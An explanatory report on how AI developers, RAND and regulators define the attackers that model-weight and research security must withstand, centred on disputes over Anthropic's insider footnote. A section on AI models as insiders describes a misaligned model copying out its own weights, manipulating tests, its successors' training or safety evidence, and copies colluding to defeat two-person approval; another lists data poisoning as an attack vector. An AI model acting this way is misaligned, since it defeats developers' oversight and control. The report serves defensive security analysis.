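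Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that the US government clearance process is too slow for the AI industry and that, by informal estimate, a large share of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. The draft leaves open how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether the intensive monitoring it calls for is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Nevo proposes that federal agencies develop a screening process for AI staff, if necessary with exceptions to employment law, for which the nuclear industry offers a precedent.

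Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. They conclude that AI companies face state threats that no company can address alone. They include adapted staff vetting among the field's priorities, but it is not on the experts' list of the ten most important, which begins with a national strategy to deter states from attacking. Several of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

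Two more technical questions could change the design. The authors don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. They therefore forbid direct network links between weight enclaves, and companies must move any data above the outgoing limit on encrypted physical media. These rules might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The authors are also unsure whether chips with the necessary security features will be available in time.

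### RAND's levels for research know-how

The SL5 Standard protects research mainly by putting it inside the same perimeter as the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues start from the know-how itself, which they call "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A thief without them could still sell the insight to someone who has them.

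RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The resulting list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. Most carry over from the study of weights, but six are new:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation
- surveillance from outside the premises
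- surveillance from inside the premises
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model collects or leaks insights.

The feasibility scores behind this list can't be reliably compared with the 2024 scores, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the scoring in two ways. In one chapter, they say the experts rated each attack from 1 to 5. In another, they say the experts gave yes-or-no judgements, which RAND combined and converted to a five-point scale. On the second description, a 3 would reflect how many experts considered an attack feasible, whereas in 2024 it meant a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success.

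RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five attacker classes. The levels differ mainly in how strictly a company divides its research into compartments, so that no single person or break-in exposes all of it.

| Level | Attacker | Division of research | Examples of other added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | OC1 | None required | Software that detects intrusions on key devices |
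| ISL2 | OC2 | Informal: teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Exit procedures for departing staff, no sensitive insights over insecure channels |
| ISL3 | OC3 | Formal compartments with access lists and codewords | No personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | OC4 | Compartments separated by encryption | Strict rules on foreign travel, checks on people leaving secure workspaces |
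| ISL5 | OC5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on insights, on-site living quarters |

These levels are in addition to the levels for weights, which RAND now calls WSL1 to WSL5. A company might reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are mainly after the weights. A claim of "security level 4" is therefore ambiguous unless the company names the asset it covers.

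Research insights need a different adversary statement from model weights, partly because of where they are kept. A company can list every server that holds its weights, and from SL2 upwards RAND bans them from laptops, which removes whole categories of attack. Insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. RAND could analyse weights in five settings, such as training and public access, but it dropped this approach for insights and looked at the properties of each one: how complex it is, how many people need it, its form and whether outsiders can infer it from a model's behaviour. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the simplest, and workshop participants pointed out that one could leak through an overheard phone call.

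The attacker's resources are also less informative when the target is a research secret. The experts judged several attack vectors feasible even for OC1, the amateur with $1,000, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering and former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because someone on the defending side makes a mistake. RAND's scale ranks attackers by what they can bring to an operation, so it does little to distinguish them when success depends on a researcher revealing a secret in conversation. A useful description of the adversary for research insights would also have to specify who already knows the secret and whom they are likely to meet.

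RAND counts an insider who passes on an insight as acting without authorisation, even if that person was authorised to know it. A company can usually revoke an employee's access to weights on their last day of work, but it cannot make them forget an insight. Some insights remain valuable for years, while others lose their value within weeks because a competitor finds the same thing independently. Withstanding OC4 is much easier for three weeks than for three years, so a claim about protecting insights should include a duration.

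Specialists disagree about how far to take compartments. RAND treats them as the central principle of insight security and the main structural defence against a planted employee. Thiergart had warned in 2025 that the extreme compartments typical of US government programmes would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. RAND's own experts largely agreed on the benefits and drawbacks of strict measures but disagreed about whether the insights justified them. They also split by background over advanced physical measures such as soundproofing. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether these were worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks that have never become public, or they may simply be used to working that way, and outsiders cannot tell which.

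### What public rules require

Governments have started to write rules on AI security as well. The rules differ mainly in who gets to choose the attacker.

| Rule | Attacker named | Who decides how capable it is |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outsiders who are not states, insiders and others the company expects | The company |
| California's SB 53 | Internal or external parties | The company |
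| US defence act for 2026, section 1513 | Left to a Defense Department framework | The Defense Department |
| Standards under the September 2026 White House accord | Not yet known: due by 31 January 2027 | Not yet known |

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring companies to state their assumed adversary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, requires each company that signs to define a "Security Goal" specifying the attackers its measures should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The list does not name states. A company with a very capable model could hardly claim that no state would be interested in it, but the Code leaves that judgement to the company and sets no minimum for the attacker's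 budget, skill or number of attempts.

A company could therefore choose a weak attacker and declare its defences adequate. The Code limits this in two ways. It lists measures for every signatory, such as encrypting unreleased weights and registering every device that holds them, and a company that omits one must meet the same objective another way. The company must also explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet its goal and how far they follow relevant guidance, such as RAND's weight study, which the Code names as an example. RAND's levels are thus part of European regulation, although no company has to adopt one. The company may send its explanation through a secure channel, so the public may never see it.

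The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are free to download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but less so for sabotage, since a weaker model that customers rely on may still be worth attacking. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company which follows the Code complies with the EU's AI Act.

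California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This wording covers every attacker from OC1 to OC5, so each company still decides how strong an attacker to prepare for. The public can read the framework, except for passages the company removes for reasons such as security.

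The US defence act for the 2026 fiscal year gives the task to the Defense Department instead. Section 1513, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the defence secretary to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, says the department must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits, and mentions no particular attacker. According to Mondaq's legal analysis, *CMMC for AI*, the framework will become part of the department's procurement rules and its certification programme for contractors. Contracts would then require companies to defend against any attacker the department chose, which neither the EU nor California has attempted. The requirement would cover only AI that companies develop, store, host or deploy for the department, so a company's most advanced research model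 could fall outside it.

Outsiders know even less about the White House's framework for reviewing new models before release, which followed an executive order of June 2026. The administration has not published it. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some of the contents have leaked. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that companies would keep submitted models in high-security environments during a 30-day review, log all access in detail and restrict their own employees' access. The restriction on employees suggests a concern about insiders, but outsiders cannot confirm this or find out how capable an external attacker the environments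 should withstand, whereas for nuclear plants they at least know the kind of attacker.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a separate set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later, by 31 January 2027. It is not yet known whether those standards will name an attacker or leave the choice to each company. Without a stated attacker, an auditor can check that a company's controls exist and work as intended, but has no fixed standard for judging whether they are strong enough.

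## Which insiders the defences must withstand

A company can publish a list of the attackers it promises to stop and still leave readers unsure who is included. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes one list of attackers that its defences should withstand and another of attackers that they don't have to withstand. In May 2025 it rewrote a footnote about insiders. By November, a critic and Anthropic staff were arguing over whether the footnote exempted the company from having to stop data centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

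### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for any model that reaches either of two "capability thresholds". The CBRN-3 threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The AI R&D-4 threshold is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. To meet the standard, the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

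| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with novel attacks or by compromising an insider |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop novel attacks |
| Corporate espionage teams | |
| Internal employees, with exceptions in a footnote | Sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders (the exceptions) |
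| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to the harm they could already do. Its choice of assumed adversary therefore depends on what a thief would gain from the weights as well as how hard the thief would be to stop.

The entries overlap because some describe who an attacker is acting for and others describe the attacker's position relative to the company. If a rival firm pays an Anthropic engineer to copy the weights, that engineer is both an internal employee and part of a corporate espionage effort. Anthropic gives no rule for deciding which entry applies, even though only the entry for employees has exceptions.

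### The footnote of 14 May 2025

In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025), Anthropic committed to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", who had to meet both conditions to be excluded. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, it promised robust controls only against "basic insider risk" and excluded any insider who is sophisticated or state-compromised, even if not both.

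| Employee | Footnote in version 2.1 | Footnote in version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot get access to systems that process the weights, acts alone | Covered | Covered |
| Has such access or can request it, acts alone or for criminals | Covered | Excluded |
| Cannot get such access, works for a state | Covered unless highly sophisticated | Excluded |
| Has such access or can request it, works for a state | Covered unless highly sophisticated | Excluded |

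The second row shows the most important change. The two rows about states changed less than they appear to have, because the main text of both versions already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise".

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. The term describes access rather than skill, so a researcher who works with the weights every day counts as sophisticated even if they know nothing about hacking. A basic insider is one who "does not have" access, and may be an expert hacker. An employee who has no access but could request it fits both definitions, though Anthropic presumably means to count that employee as sophisticated.

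The size of the excluded group depends on who can request access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that any employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission then expires automatically. If only a small team may apply, the promise to withstand insiders still covers most of the staff, but if every employee may apply, it covers nobody, because every employee counts as a sophisticated insider.

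RAND's security level 3 (SL3), by contrast, requires protection against insiders with significant access to sensitive resources. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3, even though both are numbered 3.

Anthropic gives its reasons in a changelog on the last page of version 2.2. For weapons, it worries mainly about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thinks a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) is more likely to cause this than theft, and argues that the relatively small number of employees who could steal a model do not significantly affect the risk. For automated research, it worries mainly about sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally requires no theft. In its online log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision".

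Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people end up with the model, because one thief can publish the weights.

### Greenblatt's objections

Eight days after the new footnote took effect, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The next day, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that a company should not quietly lower its requirements at the last minute so that it can meet them.

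Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's defences had not met the old standard. Anthropic described its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, since it had not determined that the model needed it. But Anthropic's policy requires it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show otherwise, and it could not do so for Opus 4. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May, the stricter footnote applied until then. Greenblatt allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, or a weakness that a late assessment revealed and Anthropic then covered until the policy changed. Outsiders had no way to tell, and Greenblatt complained more broadly that they had to take compliance on trust.

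Greenblatt pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew what fraction of employees the exclusion covered. Anthropic had not explained "systems that process model weights", and the phrase might include anyone who can work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface. That could be much of the technical staff.

The exclusion may also weaken the promise about criminals. Gangs often get in by hijacking an employee's account, so a company that could not stop the employee may not be able to stop the gang either. Anthropic's two-person approval partly addresses this, because one hijacked account should no longer be enough. It also hinders a dishonest employee acting alone. A company can still have defences against a group its policy excludes, but if they fail, it has not broken a commitment.

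Greenblatt also disputed both of Anthropic's reasons, arguing that thieves might take a model for its commercial value and that it could then spread to people who want weapons. If a hostile or less careful group stole a model that can replace a junior researcher, it could considerably speed up that group's AI development. ASL-3 would have to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, which for research meant dramatically accelerating AI progress. Greenblatt thought the lower research threshold should probably trigger the stronger ASL-4 security instead.

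Despite these criticisms, Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security matters less at the weapons threshold, did not consider a temporary weakness around Opus 4 a big deal, and thought most other companies had worse policies. Anthropic had also published a comparison of the old and new wording, which made the criticism possible.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

The November 2025 dispute was about people who do not work for Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did.

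Habryka started from the promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, which on its face includes teams at those three companies. Customers can use Claude in many of the providers' regions, so Habryka inferred that many ordinary data centres hold copies of the weights. If a senior executive at a provider ordered a theft, the provider's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka believed that a competent team could then extract the weights. Anthropic had published a paper on what would make this much harder, which Habryka took as a sign that the data centres Anthropic used did not yet meet the paper's recommendations.

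Habryka thought the exemption for about ten non-state groups did not help Anthropic, because the cloud providers would not be acting for a state or need a novel attack, and a list long enough to include them would almost certainly have to include more than ten groups.

Habryka did not expect such a theft, putting the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. But Anthropic's promise to withstand certain types of attacker was not limited to those with a strong motive. RAND's feasibility scores, by contrast, already take into account whether an attacker would dare to try.

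Two people from Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, whom Habryka identifies as the company's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named. Clinton could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added privately that the May footnote addressed the concerns.

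Habryka refers to the other person only as "Holden", evidently Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and has written about its policy elsewhere. Karnofsky first replied that the May footnote put Habryka's whole scenario out of scope, because people with authorised access are insiders whoever employs them, and cited a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners. For models of this ability, Karnofsky was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

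Karnofsky's later comments narrowed the exclusion. He had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but still did not know why the footnote also referred to systems that process the weights. His reading put partner staff in scope if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details.

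The discussion had by then produced three meanings of "insider", with different results for a cloud executive who has no authorised access to the weights but orders staff to steal them:

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Did Anthropic promise to stop this executive? |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors, with access to systems that process the weights (Habryka) | Yes, as an outside attacker |
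| Anyone with access to systems that process the weights, whoever employs them (the footnote without "internal employees") | No |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's later comments) | Yes |

Habryka estimated that the second meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that most readers would expect. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber those who did.

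Once Karnofsky had accepted that some partner staff were in scope, the main question was whether they could take the weights. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can reach customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this protection. The reply was that people with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating such protections. Neither side published evidence about the machines that hold Claude, and nobody established which cloud company staff have authorised access.

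### What the policy's text supports

Version 2.2 mostly supports Habryka on the meaning of the word. Anthropic attached the footnote to the phrase "internal employees", and in the changelog it justifies the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. Its baseline security rules cover the insider risk programme under "Workforce" and vendors separately under "Supply chain".

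There is some evidence for a broader meaning. The footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access and does not mention their employer. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to have "insider threat protections", so it sometimes uses "insider" for threats inside other companies. But this does not show that Anthropic meant to exclude partners' insiders from its promise. Anthropic must also document how its models will meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner has different safeguards, which is evidence against the broader meaning.

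Defining insiders by access alone would also have the odd effect of weakening Anthropic's commitment as it shared the weights more widely. Whenever it gave another company access to the relevant machines, it would no longer have to withstand attacks by that company's staff. Habryka argued that Anthropic could then send unencrypted weights to the heads of rival companies without breaching its policy. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone out of scope as a security incident. That is surely true, but treating a theft as an incident is different from having committed to prevent it.

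Even if Habryka is right about the word, Anthropic has not necessarily breached the standard. The standard requires high protection against "most attackers", and Anthropic could argue that a few teams at its cloud providers are a small exception. Habryka takes it to mean that Anthropic must withstand every group on the list, which is the more natural reading because the list would otherwise mean little. But whether the cloud providers' teams could steal the weights depends on confidential arrangements.

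Under the policy, Anthropic resolves unintentional ambiguity by following the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Outsiders may not learn the company's interpretation until somebody challenges it. Karnofsky promised to push for a clarification or revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", which implies that some insiders are not employees. The controls it recommends in that passage cover employees and contractors, up to the chief executive, but the passage does not mention cloud providers' staff.

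### The AI model as an insider

Anthropic also counts its own models as insiders. In version 3.4, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

A model can fit the definition of an insider better than a cloud executive does. Developers give models legitimate access to code, documents and computer systems so that the models can do research and engineering. By May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine changes to its code, and that review is a security measure. A model that tried to cause harm from such a position could use the access it already had.

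Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, covered "containment", which was supposed to address a model copying itself out as well as people stealing it, though not really at ASL-3, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 rewrite. The 2024 version covered only security. Version 2.2 dealt with hostile models through a separate requirement that Anthropic, at AI R&D-4, write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. In the changelog, Anthropic justified excluding human insiders at that threshold partly by pointing to the danger from AI systems inside the company, but the security standard's list of attackers did not include any AI system.

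The SL5 Standard does name misaligned models as a distinct insider threat, although its first version has no measures specific to them. Some of its general measures should still help. A cap on outgoing data would slow a model that tried to copy out its own weights just as much as it would slow a human thief, because the file is the same size. Measures that depend on human psychology or on people being independent of each other carry over less well:

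| Measure against human insiders | How it carries over to an AI model |
|---|---|
| Background checks and interviews | A developer can test a model far more often than an employee, but the model may recognise and manipulate the tests |
| Approval by a second person | A second copy of the same model may share the first one's goals |
| Access limited to what the job requires | Works in much the same way, at some cost to the model's usefulness |
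| Fear of dismissal or prison | Has no clear equivalent, though the developer can retrain the model or shut it down |

An AI insider may also have aims other than stealing the weights. Anthropic expects the near-term risk to come mainly from models that AI companies use extensively in their own work. Such a model might manipulate how the company trains and deploys its successors, or the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe. It could do either without accessing the weights, so a definition that ranks insiders by their access to systems that process weights could classify a very dangerous model as a basic insider.

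Someone could also turn a model against its developer by tampering with its training, much as a state might recruit an employee. In version 3.4, Anthropic plans to look for training processes or data that conflict with the published principles meant to shape its models. It recommends that companies that have largely automated their research make a strong argument either that nobody has trained dangerous goals into a model, deliberately or by accident, or that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself for other reasons.

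Anthropic also recommends some measures against misaligned models that are common defences against human insiders: dividing systems into compartments, restricting access, reviewing code and monitoring behaviour. It also recommends assessing whether a model could commit sabotage unnoticed, and gathering evidence on whether it is inclined to deceive. These assessments become harder to trust as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the results. A company that suspects an employee can usually assign investigators whom the employee cannot influence, but a company that relies on its models for most of its analysis may have few investigators who are independent of them.

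## Attackers named in company safety policies, and how the wording has changed

Critics could dispute Anthropic's footnote on insiders because Anthropic had published a list of attackers and kept the older versions online. Other leading developers have been less specific about attackers. Google DeepMind has said how strong its security should become as its models grow more dangerous, and xAI has named one type of attacker for all its models. OpenAI and Meta have published lists of protective measures without naming the outsiders they are meant to stop.

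### What five companies have published

Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, which matter for theft because a thief can copy the weights of an unreleased model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch asked OpenAI to discuss, as Anthropic does, which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not.

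In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The security chapter lists encryption, approval by several people, access logs, outside audits and other controls, but it names no class of outside attacker and ties no control to a level of model ability. Its entry for insider threats covers employees and contractors. The same entry includes running models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with restricted outgoing connections, so OpenAI apparently considers its models possible insiders too.

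The EU's Code of Practice requires each signatory to define the attackers its security should stop. OpenAI describes its document as the public summary of the framework it keeps for the Code. OpenAI may therefore have named these attackers to the EU's AI Office, but the public cannot tell whether it did.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security roughly in line with RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate a research team's work. RAND names the attackers for each level, and at SL3 they include the kind of insider that Anthropic excluded three months later.

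Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 called for protection against hacking and theft without naming the attackers. For its most dangerous category of model, it asked for this protection only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI stated in its August 2025 framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Read literally, that includes a disgruntled xAI engineer acting alone, which would make xAI's claim about insiders broader than Anthropic's, but xAI probably had outsiders in mind.

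Companies revise these documents often, so the table dates each edition.

| Company and edition | Attackers named | Model ability that triggers the requirement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For its own commitment, none. For the whole industry, from small teams up to teams backed by leading states | Rises in steps with the danger | Anthropic keeps its present protections regardless of rivals. Stronger ones depend on rivals or on a clear lead |
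| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | No outsiders. Employees and contractors as insiders | High before deployment, Critical during development | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Those that RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 should stop | Weapons and cyber (SL2), faster AI research (SL3), automated AI research (SL4) | A recommendation to the field, which Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on others following |
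| Meta, February 2025 | None | High and Critical risk | At Critical, what is feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | Not tied to ability | None stated |

None of the five companies has unconditionally promised to withstand a targeted operation by a state. Those that mention such attackers do so in recommendations.

### A study of twelve frameworks

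In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) rated the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

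The study places weight security under risk treatment, in a category it calls containment, which covers controls against theft of a model or a model copying itself out. In the study's ideal, a company sets two thresholds in advance, a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard of protection, and must meet the second once the first is reached. For example, a company might commit to security that stops OC3 attackers once a model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. The company should also explain why that protection keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit, and commit to pausing if it cannot provide it.

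The companies did badly on the parts of this scheme that would determine how strong an attacker they must defend against. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. They also tended to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance. Unless a company says how much risk it accepts, nobody can work out whether it needs to stop only criminals or states as well.

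Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. For the treatment of risk alone, such a company would also score 54 per cent, compared with a median of 21 per cent. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, although even one that adopted every best practice would fall well short of the study's ideal.

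The scores depend on that ideal, which comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of this study. Readers who doubt that nuclear-style risk management suits AI will give the low scores less weight. The scores also measure whether a commitment exists in writing, not its quality or whether the company keeps it. The study came out two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so Anthropic's score applies to the old text.

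The study found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat from the commitment without a log of changes.

### Telling a clarification from a retreat

A change in wording merely clarifies a company's promise if every theft that would have broken the promise under the old wording would still break it under the new wording. The change narrows the promise if the promise no longer covers some attackers. It makes the promise conditional if the promise still covers the same attackers, but only when something else is true, such as rivals taking similar precautions.

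Anthropic's policy is the best one to apply the test to, because the company publishes every version with a summary of its changes. The company's labels for these changes are not always reliable, and one change can belong to more than one category.

### Anthropic's wording from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a two-part standard for what it called ASL-3 models. Non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be unable to steal them without significant expense. The second part was vague because the policy didn't define "significant", but it did cover states.

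Version 2.0, in October 2024, introduced lists of attackers in and out of scope, and placed state programmes that specifically target Anthropic out of scope. Anthropic's changelog describes this as having "clarified which actors are in and out of scope". The change did make the standard clearer, but by the test above it also narrowed it. If an intelligence service had cheaply stolen an ASL-3 model in a targeted operation, Anthropic would have fallen short of the 2023 standard but not of the 2024 one.

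The same version removed a commitment to protect models at the level below, ASL-2, against large-scale attacks and against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model. Anthropic reasoned that ASL-2 models lacked potentially harmful abilities, and said that distillation remained a concern for more capable models.

One change in version 2.0 did not weaken the policy. Anthropic stopped prescribing particular safeguards at ASL-3 and instead specified the result it wanted, which was high protection against the attackers on the first list. A company can comply with every item on a list of controls even after the list has become obsolete. Naming the attackers also gives outsiders a standard to check the company against, which is why Habryka could later ask whether Anthropic was protected against espionage teams at its cloud providers.

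In March 2025, version 2.1 separated two levels of ability in AI research and added a new weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In the policy, these states are potential users whose abilities the model might increase, not the attackers that weight security has to stop. A reader who searches the policy for "state" can easily confuse the two. Two months later, the company narrowed its promise on insiders.

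### Version 3.0: what Anthropic will do alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that sentence. Its main table has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and another for what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the measures in the second column alone.

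The division is still there in version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026. Leaving aside a row on misaligned models, the table treats theft as follows:

| What the model can do | Attackers the industry should withstand | What Anthropic commits to alone |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams; opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
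| Stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups, which probably means about RAND SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Any team, including those backed by top-tier states, which probably means about RAND SL4; insiders with maximal access | Research projects on unprecedented levels of security, plus logging, alignment tests and published risk reports |

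The most demanding attackers are all in the middle column. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy would have required the "ASL-4" security standard for models at the higher thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, equates that standard with RAND SL4. SL4 is now only a recommendation. This is the clearest example of a promise becoming conditional, because the attacker is the same but whether Anthropic must withstand it depends on other companies.

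Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic commits to alone, which is the binding part of the policy. Version 2.0 had moved from measures to attackers, and version 3.0 moved these commitments back to measures. Anthropic no longer lists the attackers in and out of scope. It promises instead to keep its ASL-3 protections, which it describes as including screening systems, access controls and "a number of noteworthy security controls". If criminals become much better at breaking in, more of them could succeed without Anthropic breaking this promise. Anthropic adds that it expects to go on meeting the industry standard for the first row but cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

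Readers can disagree about how much this matters. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. thezvi, in the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approved of Anthropic naming SL4 and recommending protection against insiders up to the chief executive. The recommendation does describe an adversary better than anything in the 2025 text, which excluded most of those insiders, but Anthropic has not committed to following it.

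### A standard that may be too low for its own attacker

In the third row of the table, the attacker and the security level do not match. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that theft will not significantly help any team to cause a catastrophe, "including those backed by top-tier states", and says this would probably mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4. But RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by leading states (OC4), and it calls for SL5 against the same states' much larger top-priority operations (OC5).

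A model that could automate AI research is the kind of target for which a state might mount a top-priority operation. If a state did so, SL4 would not be enough for the argument that Anthropic asks developers to make. Anthropic may have chosen SL4 because it is more achievable. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks standards such as SL5 are not currently possible. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research aimed at "the world's best-resourced attackers", which hints that SL4 leaves a gap. Anthropic reported that by April 2026 it had launched the research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work.

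In another passage, Anthropic says it would base security requirements on the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies and other actors inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

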